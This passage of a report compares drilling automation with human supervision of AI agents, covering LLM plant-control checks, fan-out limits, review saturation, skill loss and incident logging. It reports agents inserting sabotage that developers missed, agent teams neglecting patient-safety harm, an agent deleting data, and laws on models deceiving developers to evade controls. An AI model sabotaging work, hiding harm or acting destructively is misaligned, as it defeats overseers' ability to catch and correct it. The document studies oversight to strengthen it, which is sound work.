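The researchers ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18. They then tested four small language models with five ways of checking a proposed command:

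- **None:** The software checks only that the command is valid.
- **Second opinion:** The same model reviews the proposal in a separate call.
- **Simulation:** A copy of the plant predicts the next 30 minutes.
- **Rules:** Fixed rules check the evidence for the command, the agent's authority, the operating procedure and whether the action is reversible. Opening the emergency gas release, for example, requires evidence of high pressure and a recovery plan.
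- **Rules and simulation:** The proposal has to pass both.

The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios:

| Model | None | Second opinion | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
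| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Most of the improvement came from having an agent at all. For the three larger models, the checks made little consistent difference when the agent acted only after new events. They seemed more useful when GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes, perhaps because it had more chances to do damage. The researchers ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance.

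A bad command could do more harm than no command. In one scenario, a tank was leaking and the unchecked agent lowered the target for the tank's liquid level, so the plant drew more liquid out. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. With the simulation check, the agent reduced the feed and kept enough liquid in the tank until the leak ended. The second opinion was the least reliable check, possibly because a model reviewing its own work is likely to repeat its mistakes.

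If no proposal passed the rules, the software sent no new command. Doing nothing is a poor safe state for a plant in which 18 of 20 faults led to a stop when nobody acted. Yet the rules seem to have made the smallest model more active. When a single pump failed, Llama 3.2 3B started the spare within 2.5 minutes with the rules in place and did nothing without them. The rules also required the model to fill in a structured record and gave it feedback after each rejection. This may have helped more than blocking bad commands did, but the study can't separate these effects.

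The test conditions were easier than those in a real plant. The simulation check used an exact copy of the plant, which no real operator has, and the researchers paused the plant while the agent was deciding. With Mistral 7B and the simulation check, a decision took 6.75 minutes on average. The fastest fault stopped the plant in 6.9 minutes, and in a separate test the monitoring software needed two minutes to confirm a fault of that type, so in real time the decision would probably have come too late. With GPT-5 nano and the rules, a decision took only 28 seconds.

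In four scenarios in which the column lost most of its cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted command that would keep the plant within its limits, though a combination might have worked. The best response in their analysis was to call for help. Without a successful intervention, the plant stopped 9 to 13 minutes after the first fault, so anyone called would have had less time than that to understand and solve the problem. If the person was late, the interlocks would still stop the plant, at an assumed cost of $20,000.

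## Staffing reductions and workload

A call for help only works if somebody is free to answer it. Automation can leave fewer people free, because a company that automates part of a job can assign the remaining work to a smaller staff.

Staffing for the average is risky when emergencies are rare. Suppose the work on a rig needs 1.5 people in a normal hour and four during a kick, and the crew spends two of the month's 720 hours on kicks (invented figures). The average is:

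(718 × 1.5 + 2 × 4) ÷ 720 = 1.51 people

An emergency such as a kick barely changes the average workload, so two people seem like plenty. If automation then cuts routine work to the equivalent of 0.8 people, the average falls to 0.81 and one person seems enough, although a kick may still need four.

Automated well control is a partial exception because it takes over some of the emergency work too. It closes the well, which is the most urgent step, but someone still has to bring the kick out. The company can wake people or call them in from shore to help, so the minimum safe number on duty depends on how long the well can safely stay closed before they arrive.

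### How many systems one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, propose a measure called fan-out, which is an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once. It can be written as:

systems per person = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

The unattended time is how long a system keeps making acceptable progress after the person turns away. If that is 12 minutes and each visit takes 3, the person can visit four other systems before the first needs attention again, so one person can supervise 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5 systems.

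With five systems, the person is busy all the time and the systems have to need help in turn. In reality they sometimes need it together. If each independently needs attention 20% of the time (3 minutes in every 15), the chance that two or more need it at once is:

1 − 0.8^5 − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8^4 = 26%

The two subtracted terms are the chance that no system needs attention and the chance that exactly one does.

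This is optimistic for a single supervisor, because a system still needs attention while it waits. In a standard queueing model, where both times vary randomly around the same averages, two or more of the five systems need attention 55% of the time. Each request waits 3.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.4 minutes if the person supervises only three systems. A 3.7-minute wait hardly matters when an agent needs a file name, but during a kick of 4 barrels per minute it would let another 15 barrels into the well.

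The assumption that systems need attention independently of each other also tends to fail in emergencies. If it held, all five would need attention together only 0.03% of the time. But if five agents use the same database and it goes down, they all stop at once, and the last waits 12 minutes for attention.

Olsen and Goodrich warn that attention time rises with the number of systems, since the person has to remember the state of each. If a visit takes 4 minutes instead of 3, the same formula gives four systems. They also point out that a robot can seem to make good progress while heading into a dead end. An AI agent's unattended time should therefore be counted only until the work goes wrong, which may be long before the agent stops to ask a question.

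The user doesn't know in advance when an agent will need attention. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can, and finds that the two most common fan-out models overestimate the number of robots a person can handle. If an agent could safely work for 12 minutes but its user checks after 6, the user can supervise only three agents. A user who checks too late can start more agents, but some of them will be stuck or doing the wrong thing.

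### The Transocean Enabler audit

Workload on a real rig also depends on who is available and what the company rewards. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021) covers a five-day visit to Transocean Enabler, a rig that was drilling for the oil company Equinor with automated drilling control. The auditors held 13 interviews, read documents and watched the systems in use. They found six nonconformities, or breaches of the regulations:

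- Equinor had not checked whether Transocean handled the risks of the new systems properly.
- Transocean had not ensured that everyone knew the specific systems on the rig.
- It had not done the required analyses before introducing them.
- It organized the work in a way that put too much strain on people.
- Its procedures were incomplete.
- It couldn't show that the crew could deal with alarms in time.

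The fourth breach is the most closely related to staffing. Equipment operators could sit in the chair for three to six hours, and sometimes for a whole shift. Transocean had no guidance on the maximum length of a session, and the crew decided case by case, depending on the work and whether a competent replacement was available. Interviewees said the mental strain of long sessions could affect their vigilance.

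Replacements were often hard to find. Transocean frequently hired temporary staff from agencies and set no requirements for their knowledge of the rig's own systems. Senior managers on board assessed each person without a systematic process. When a temporary worker couldn't do a demanding job, a permanent employee had to take it on as extra work. A fully staffed crew could therefore still have too few people who could take over from the automation.

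The crew was also under pressure to work quickly. The auditors saw 28 small performance targets that measured individual operations in minutes and seconds, and progress was reviewed in daily meetings. To get ahead of schedule, crews ran so many operations in parallel that they could become less vigilant about the current one. Interviewees said the time pressure affected safe working.

Drillers were expected to use automatic mode by default, and some interviewees said the threshold for choosing manual control was high. This may be partly because Equinor measured Transocean on speed and on efficient use of the automated systems, so a driller who switched to manual control could make the rig look worse on both. The targets may therefore have discouraged drillers from intervening, even though that was part of their job.

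Thirteen interviews on one rig can't show how common these problems are. The auditors were looking for breaches, and they didn't measure workload or compare it with the period before automation. Some of the strain is certainly older. Oil & Gas Journal's *Norwegian groups study drillers' work* (2008) reports a survey of 187 drillers on 34 drilling units in 2007. About half felt they had too many tasks, half couldn't always take a break when they needed one, and a third sometimes lost concentration in the chair. Among other remedies, the contractors proposed more relief from the assistant driller and the tool pusher, which only works if the company keeps those people and doesn't fill their shifts with other work.

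The regulator has drawn wider conclusions from its audits. Linn Iren Vestly Bergh, one of the three auditors on Transocean Enabler, said in Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Technology must be tailored to human factors* that digital projects need research on human performance in every phase. Bergh et al. analysed the regulator's audits in 2024 and found a lack of focus on human factors in technology development. SINTEF (2025) quotes that finding in its handbook for CRIOP, a method for checking control rooms. The analysis suggests that Transocean Enabler was not an isolated case, but it isn't independent confirmation, since Bergh worked on both the analysis and the Transocean Enabler audit.

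### Remote centres and smaller crews

Companies can also move some monitoring to shore. *An Eye Tracking Based Framework for Safety Improvement of Offshore Operations* traces the idea to the 1980s and describes onshore centres that receive live data from the site. Staff at the early centres monitored the operation and gave the crew expert help. Such a centre adds observers, so it reduces staffing only if the company then removes people from the rig or assigns several rigs to one expert. The latter brings back the fan-out problem.

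Johnsen and Winge (2023) write in *Human Factors and safety in automated and remote operations* that companies have moved to remote operation to cut costs and to get people away from hazards. The second reason is a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that automation reduces the number of people working near a well from 20 to 12. If an accident kills the same share of those present in both cases, the expected number of deaths falls unless the change makes accidents more than 67% more likely (20 ÷ 12 = 1.67). This calculation leaves out pollution and the loss of the rig, which don't depend on how many people are present.

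Automation can also free attention. A driller who no longer adjusts a choke by hand can watch the drill floor instead. Some automatic systems also save lives. Johnsen and Winge cite one on F-16 fighter jets that prevents collisions with the ground and had averted four disasters. They conclude that automation seems to support safety when it is carefully designed, but that people still need to oversee critical operations.

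Their review also includes examples of careless design. In one cargo system, the remote operator couldn't see the valves' positions or move them, and had to ask somebody on site. At the Tosco Avon refinery, where an accident killed one worker and injured 46, some temperature readings were available only on panels beside the equipment. If a company removes people from a site but leaves essential gauges there, somebody may have to walk up to the equipment just when it is most dangerous.

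Few published studies seem to measure how much automation has reduced rig crews. Johnsen and Winge found no earlier systematic review of the safety of automation or remote operation. In their petroleum review, Saghafian and colleagues, including Johnsen, called for further standards for facilities with few or no people on board and found little empirical evidence on specific design measures. Claims that a rig can or can't run safely with a much smaller crew are therefore mostly predictions.

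### One person, several AI agents

One person can end up supervising more AI agents without any staff cuts, because a user only has to open another window to add one. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) runs between three and eight agents in a grid of terminals. Another entry describes saving bigger tasks, which take an hour or two each, for times when the developer is distracted. This is a sensible use of time, but it means the agent does its longest unattended runs when the developer is paying little attention.

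Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents at Microsoft Research. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. Participants' maximums were typically between three and eight, though one sent small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. All 14 found the coordination and monitoring burdensome. The signals they most consistently missed were agents' questions and errors, which needed an immediate response. Some discovered later that an agent had been waiting.

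The researchers then built a dashboard that shows which agent needs attention, along with a planning tool and a log. They tested it with 16 developers, who had 20 minutes for six small programming tasks with the new tools and 20 minutes for six others without them:

| Average per person | Without the new tools | With the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed | 4.19 | 5.69 |
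| Agents they expected to supervise comfortably in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The first two rows are measurements, while the last is the participants' prediction. Participants did not feel significantly more in control with the new tools or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tasks left out reviewing the code, so the experiment shows that a dashboard helps people keep more agents busy, but it does not show that they catch the agents' mistakes.

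Error rates come mainly from studies of people working with a single agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, though the share of defects they found varied substantially. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that an agent had inserted. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

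We don't have a good estimate of how these rates change as the number of agents grows, but we would be surprised if they improved. Someone with five agents has to choose which one to examine closely, and the results from *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that their confidence is a poor guide. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users also have to pursue a goal while overseeing an agent, much as a driller has to make progress while watching for a kick. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 developers, the tasks were small enough that watching the agent live was optional. Larger tasks could be harder to supervise.

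A supervisor can't read everything that coding agents write. According to figures cited by Long and colleagues, the agents produce between 34 and 47 tokens (pieces of words) per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. Even at the slower rate, ten minutes of continuous output would take about 64 minutes to read. For someone who read it all, the fan-out formula gives 10 ÷ 64 + 1, or about 1.2 agents. Agents spend some of their time waiting for tests, and much of what they write isn't worth reading, but anyone who supervises five of them is clearly skipping most of their output.

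### Whether review keeps up

Companies can catch mistakes later, when a colleague reviews the finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of a change in workload. The study followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that somebody normally reviews before they take effect.

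The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level by April 2026, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, this works out roughly as follows:

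| Type of review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew ninefold. Automated review covered many of these, rising from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

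It isn't clear that this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss some defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may have been right that many changes didn't need a human reviewer, but it could also be building up problems that nobody has found yet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the loss of real scrutiny when there is too much agent activity, and warns that it can set in long before a failure reveals it.

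The pattern is less clear in open-source projects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that in leading AI projects, humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those written with it. The gap disappeared when they weighted the data by contributor, so a few very productive accounts may explain it. Humans reviewed less than 30% of pull requests from accounts that seemed to run fleets of agents.

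Since people can't read everything, Bodkin and colleagues propose checking a sample in depth. Independent auditors would pick an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't explain it, work on it would stop until they could. This would take far less time than reviewing every change, and the prospect of an audit might encourage people to understand what they approve. But it is still a proposal, and a sample can easily miss a single dangerous change.

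### When agents supervise each other

Having agents check each other's work is an obvious way to save human attention. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects safety. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and all the agents ran on its Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety target. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, that costs at least $1,445 per patient.

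Either a single agent or a team of nine built the program. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when the team built it. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

The teams tested the whole program less often, noticed the harm less often and were less likely to try to correct it when they did. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, because each agent kept to its own part. Across the five models, the average gap was 24 points. It shrank to 4, a reduction of 84%, once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had done these three things. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that differences in these behaviours caused the gap. An AI model labelled the behaviours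 after learning how each run had turned out, which could have influenced the labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

The second task, a program that recommends news articles, gave a weaker result. Most teams recommended more misinformation than a single agent did, but Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The same three behaviours consistently explained part of the difference for only one model. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

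Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy was both to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety requirements document.

This may not apply to drilling crews, because the agents' situation was unusual. They were copies of the same model, and in the basic team the coding agents couldn't talk to each other. They may also have kept to their own parts because their training rewards following instructions closely. Members of a drilling crew can talk across the cabin, remember past shifts, and may die if they get it wrong. They may also be tired or reluctant to contradict a superior. The older research that Srinivasan and colleagues cite, including John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiments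 on bystanders in emergencies, is better evidence about people.

Responsibility can also be unclear on a rig. On Transocean Enabler, one person used to be responsible for a spreadsheet that tracked the length of the drill string. A new digital record ran alongside the spreadsheet, and people disagreed about who was responsible for the new record. Assigning it to someone would have been an easy remedy, provided that person had time to do the job.

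## Training, manual practice and incident reporting

Automation takes practice away from the people who have to step in when it fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driller handles two kicks a year by hand until an automatic system starts handling 95% of them. The driller now handles one every ten years, and it is probably a difficult one, because the system couldn't deal with it. A group of 100 such drillers would face ten of these failures a year. If somebody records and shares all ten, each driller can learn from them.

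### What crews learn about the automation

On Transocean Enabler, people who joined after the crew started using the automated systems got little practical training, such as time on a simulator. Transocean expected them to learn on the job. According to Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, nobody checked the quality of this training, and Transocean hadn't set out when it should happen or what it should cover. Senior managers described mentoring as established practice, but people in several roles had no mentor.

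Learning on the job works poorly for rare failures. If the automation fails once in 1,000 hours, a trainee who works 12-hour shifts for four weeks has a 29% chance of seeing a failure. The systems on Enabler also received about 300 software updates and fixes between installation and the audit. The local procedures didn't describe the early kick detection system.

Some suppliers' staff told Holen and colleagues that nobody would need training once the robots had arrived. Other interviewees said developers and companies left training until a system was almost finished. The developers and companies had no adequate standard for what users needed to know, and crew rotations meant that untrained people went offshore to use the systems.

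The crews asked for simulator scenarios at the limits of the automation, where they had the least experience. This seems sensible, since some systems switch themselves off at those limits and a simulator can take a driller there ten times in an afternoon. One supplier had built a full-scale test facility with the same robots as the rig, where crews could practise taking over by hand, but interviewees said companies found simulator training expensive and hard to prioritise.

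*Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues, 2021) cites people in the industry who said that drillers need few formal qualifications beyond a well control certificate, and that no rule requires training on automated systems.

Drillers could also practise on the real well. Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Manual practice takes extra time, though. In a test on four Norwegian wells, reported in JPT's *ATCE Review* (2015), an automatic system started the pumps faster than drillers did, because the drillers increased the speed more cautiously. On a rig like Enabler, where operations are measured in minutes and seconds, a driller who practises by hand would look slow.

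Training also can't make up for a confusing system. Drilling Contractor (2023) quotes Teigen, who led the Enabler audit, as saying, "You can only train people so much."

### Does simulator training work?

Trainers are enthusiastic about drilling simulators, but there is little measured evidence that they work. Wilkinson and Corbett (2016), in *The use of simulators for on and off-shore training*, acknowledge that scientific evidence for realistic simulators in offshore drilling was "still lacking". Corbett was affiliated with Maersk Training, which runs simulator courses, and the paper relies mainly on what instructors and participants said about the courses. OGV Energy's *Simulator training success on Ocean GreatWhite* also bases its claim of success on feedback, collected after a drilling campaign. A campaign can go well for many reasons, and the article mentions no comparison with an untrained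 crew.

The ship simulator study described earlier did include such a comparison, and the trained officers spotted the autopilot fault far more often. But with only 12 people, a gap at least this large would arise about 8% of the time even if training had no effect.

*Drillers' cognitive skills monitoring task* (Roberts, Flin and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype test for drillers. In four simulated drilling scenarios, participants click on warning signs, say what is happening and decide whether to do a flow check or shut in the well. Fourteen people from the industry tried the test, but only four were drillers or assistant drillers. On average, they noticed 2.6 of about 5.5 warning signs, slightly more than the two that experts considered necessary for the right decision, and most decided correctly. In an earlier trial, five novices mostly noticed sudden changes rather than gradual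 ones, and none made the right decision at the right time.

This trial evaluated the test, not a training course. To evaluate a course, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of drillers to take it, then test the whole group several months later. The delay matters because, as Wilkinson and Corbett note, the industry hasn't fully considered how long skills last or how often people need refreshers.

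The test should also use unfamiliar scenarios, since drillers might remember the ones from the course. Wilkinson and Corbett warn that a narrow set of exercises can make people's responses rigid. Airline pilots regularly practise for an engine failure at take-off, which is now very rare, while some newer accidents involve subtler failures of awareness. To choose better scenarios, trainers need records of near misses, which many companies don't collect.

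### Skill loss among people who use AI

The evidence on how AI affects skills is better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower, or 0.74 standard deviations, on a later test without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of the other group. The AI users also hadn't finished the task significantly faster.

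*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes this experiment along with several others, whose results vary:

| Participants | Effect of AI on later results without it |
|---|---|
| 52 software developers learning a new programming library | 0.74 standard deviations lower |
| 1,222 people in several trials | About 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| 117 people writing essays | No detectable difference in knowledge gained |
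| 211 people in a supervised test | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

How people use AI may explain some of the variation. In the 1,222-person trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In the experiment with the positive result, people who had the AI explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they stopped having access to the AI. This suggests that users should ask an agent to explain its changes. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn.

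*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. This study has the same problem, because weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

These experiments mostly measure how well people learn something new, whereas a supervisor may lose a skill they already have. The best-known evidence on such loss is a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the decline, but it is worrying that experienced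 doctors might lose this much skill within months. A similar study of programmers could test how well they find bugs by hand before and after a year of working with agents.

We know even less about whether people can learn to supervise agents. *Agentic Education* (2026) reports on a course that taught 27 people to use Claude Code. The course measured their confidence in their skills but not their performance. On a five-point scale, their confidence rose by an average of 0.84 points, but by only 0.63 for dealing with an agent that has gone off track, one of the smallest gains.

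### Testing supervisors with planted faults

A company can test whether its supervisors would notice a failure by planting a harmless one. In a pit drill on a rig, a supervisor lifts the float in a mud tank so that the gauge shows a gain, then times the crew's response. At airports, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to test screeners.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent is Anthropic's planted-command experiment, a single study of paid testers. There seems to be no published evidence on whether regular tests would make users more vigilant. They might help, because refusing would be the right answer more often. If 1 in 1,000 real approval prompts is dangerous and the company adds ten planted ones for every 1,000 real ones, a user should refuse about 1 in 92.

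Measuring one person's performance takes many tests. Someone who catches 14 of 20 planted faults has a catch rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 90%. With 100 tests, the range would narrow to about 61% to 79%. At one test per working day, 100 tests would take about five months, so measuring a whole team is more practical. The result would probably still be too high, since people who expect tests look more carefully.

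The tests also have to be safe, so the software must block a planted command even if the user approves it. On a rig, too many drills could lead a driller to mistake a real kick for another exercise.

### How rigs record small failures

Planted faults show whether people notice problems that somebody has already thought of. Companies also need to record real faults, including those that did no harm, to learn about problems nobody thought of. On the rig Mærsk Gallant, a failed sensor caused an automatic MPD valve to open too far, and the pressure in the well fell until the crew understood what was happening. If they had noticed sooner, the failure might not have been recorded.

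Ottermo and colleagues, who work at SINTEF, studied such records for the Norwegian regulator. They held nine group interviews with a total of 37 people from oil companies, drilling contractors and suppliers, and a workshop with eight industry representatives. They found problems at every stage:

- **Detection.** Alarms and self-checks catch some deviations, and people notice others. Some rigs have a drilling recorder, which logs measurements, commands, screens and alarms. The driller can press a button when something seems odd, which sends an email to the responsible staff, but there are no formal requirements for following it up.
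- **Recording.** Causes tend to go into the maintenance system and consequences into the safety system. A worn sensor and the pressure drop it caused may therefore end up in different databases. Crews also report some deviations by phone, which allows more detail but may leave no written record.
- **Classification.** Companies use their own categories and pay most attention to downtime and which supplier caused it. The choice of category can determine who has to fix the problem, so companies may have a reason to prefer one over another. At one Norwegian offshore facility, staff classified more than half of equipment failures over six months as "other" or "unknown".

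#### Why overrides go unrecorded

Companies record some manual overrides, such as when a crew bypasses an anti-collision system because a sensor has failed. But interviewees said that when a function keeps causing stoppages and error messages, crews rarely or never report that they override or avoid it. Others often see these workarounds as improper use, so reporting one may feel like admitting misuse. The workarounds also cause no downtime, which is what companies track most systematically. Reports of them would be useful, because a function that crews keep switching off is probably badly designed or poorly understood.

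The available counts can also make automation look better than it is. One supplier recorded up to 300 cases between January and April 2021 in which its system intervened to prevent an incident or deviation. Interviewees wanted a similar count of the problems people correct by hand before they become deviations. Some companies share these corrections only by word of mouth. A company that has only the supplier's count could wrongly conclude that it no longer needs the driller.

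Crews also leave little record of anomalies they explain as harmless. In a scenario that Ottermo and colleagues constructed from experience, a data engineer sees an unexpected gain in mud volume. If the crew attributes it to temperature, they carry on and don't report it. A record of such cases would show how often these explanations are right. Such evidence could have helped the Deepwater Horizon crew assess the "bladder effect" explanation.

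The study doesn't show how many incidents go unreported. Some interviewees even praised the industry's reporting culture and said people readily reported deviations.

#### The burden on drillers

Interviewees worried that more reporting would distract drillers and that a flood of minor reports could make serious ones easy to miss. In an invented example, a driller who spent five minutes reporting each of 12 deviations in a shift would spend an hour on reports. Ottermo and colleagues therefore recommend recording deviations automatically and agreeing on common categories, so that companies can compare and share them.

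They also see risks in automatic reporting, including too many irrelevant records and too much trust in the system. A log may show that the driller switched to manual control at 3:12 am, but not that the driller did so because the pump sounded wrong. It is probably best if the software saves the data and the driller adds a sentence of explanation when things are quiet.

### What aviation does differently

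Airlines already collect much of this information automatically. Aircraft can record data from several hundred sensors, and software checks each flight against limits the airline sets at three levels of severity. The pilot may get an automatic email about a minor deviation, while serious ones involve the airline and employee representatives. Airlines must not use the data to punish individual pilots.

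Reviewing operational data can reveal a bad habit before it causes an accident. Ottermo and colleagues describe a helicopter company whose pilots had begun taking off with the nose 20 degrees below the horizon. The company spotted the trend in the data and corrected it.

Sensors don't record what a pilot believed, so aviation also relies on reports from people. Under European rules, crews must report certain incidents within 72 hours, including cases where they misunderstood the automation's mode in a way that could endanger the aircraft. In the US, NASA runs a voluntary reporting system open to people across the industry.

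The drilling industry could copy the automatic emails and the protection from punishment fairly easily. Shared limits would be harder to copy, because rigs combine equipment from different suppliers and a reading that is normal in one well can signal a problem in another.

### Near misses with AI agents

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that no widely used system collects near misses with AI. The public AI Incident Database accepts them, but it depends on news reports and voluntary submissions, and few journalists will cover a near miss such as a narrowly avoided deletion.

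AI incident-reporting law mainly covers actual harm. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. California's deadline is normally 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California requires a report without actual harm in one case, when a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. None of these laws requires a report if an agent tries to delete a customer database and fails because its account lacks permission.

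Companies can still record such cases themselves, and agent software already logs most of the necessary data. But companies shouldn't rely on software alone to find these cases. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share could be higher for agents' mistakes, since a wrong number in an invoice doesn't trigger an error message.

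*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators need to know about the agent, its instructions and its tools. The first five rows of the table are adapted from its recommendations. The other four record how people responded and how serious the near miss was, because the drilling evidence suggests these details are easily lost. In the invented example, a user asks an agent to delete test orders and interrupts it just before it deletes real ones.

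| Field | Example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software versions | Exact versions, with the date of the last update | Whether an update caused the problem |
| Instructions the model had at the time | "Delete the test orders"; an earlier warning about live data was lost in a summary | Whether the agent ignored an instruction or no longer had it |
| Permission mode and rules | Auto mode, no rule against deletions | Which limits the software enforced |
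| Tools and access | One account for both the test and live databases | Whether the agent had access it didn't need |
| Log of actions and results, with times | Connected to the live database, listed the orders, prepared the deletion | Where the task first went wrong |
| Who or what noticed | The user, who happened to be looking at the log | Whether a safeguard worked or the user was lucky |
| Time from the error to an effective stop | 40 seconds | Whether people can usually intervene in time |
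| Likely result without intervention | Loss of all orders since the last backup | How urgent the repair is |
| Amount of use | 10,000 sessions that month | How often this happens per session |

Companies often count incidents without accounting for the amount of use, which can make a trend misleading. If near misses rise from 30 to 45 a month while sessions rise from 10,000 to 30,000, the rate per session has halved, from 0.30% to 0.15%.

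The logs can contain passwords, customer data and private messages, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the report and keeping the full log for investigators. They recommend a fixed initial storage period and cite Anthropic's default of 30 days as an example. That is long enough to investigate a deleted database, which is likely to be noticed soon, but if an accountant finds a wrong tax rate after six weeks, the log may already be gone. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions, which could include preparing invoices.

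## Where the comparison between wells and AI agents holds and fails

Some drilling lessons matter more for AI agents than for wells, some matter less, and a few don't apply. How much a lesson applies depends on what it assumes about how and how fast the system fails, and what its supervisor can see.

### Independent measurement

A flow meter measures the mud coming out of the well independently of the driller and the control system. The user of an AI agent often relies on the agent's own summary. The log of commands is better evidence because ordinary software records it, but few people read all of it.

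Tests are a more practical check, provided they are independent of the agent. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes errors in 10 of 100 tasks, 5 of them because it misunderstood the task. Independent tests that catch 70% of errors would leave 3. If the agent writes the tests, they will contain the same misunderstandings, so they will miss all 5 of those errors. If they still catch 70% of the other 5, 6.5 errors will remain.

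The driller's habit of comparing several signals therefore matters more for supervising agents than for controlling wells. It is also easier to apply to agents, because a user can open the shopping cart or the spreadsheet and see what the agent did, while nobody can look at the bottom of a well.

### Known hazards and open-ended tasks

Drilling engineers know the main ways a well can get out of control, and physical laws connect these to measurements, so a gain of 5 barrels can work as a trigger. Nobody can write a complete list of an agent's possible mistakes, because whether an action is a mistake depends on what the user wanted. For example, deleting 500 orders is correct if they are test orders but disastrous if they are real.

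The lesson that an automatic trigger can catch the failure therefore applies less well to agents. Triggers work for actions that almost always deserve a check, such as deleting a database, but they won't catch a tax rate that is wrong but plausible. A company can recover some of this protection by narrowing the agent's task. If an agent only enters invoices in a ledger, for example, software can check that the totals match.

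Agents can also deal with situations that nobody listed in advance. Today's agents routinely trace a program's failure to its cause. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) cites a 2021 assessment that AI has no model of cause and effect, but that assessment is out of date. This flexibility also lets an agent do harm in ways nobody listed, as in the PocketOS deletion.

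### One emergency action or many

The main response to a kick is to close the well, so crews can practise one sequence and engineers can automate it. The rule to shut in first and investigate afterwards also works well for agents, because pausing an agent usually does little harm. A company could build a rough equivalent of the BOP, a single control that ends the agent's program and cancels its access to every account, and having one on her phone would have helped Summer Yue.

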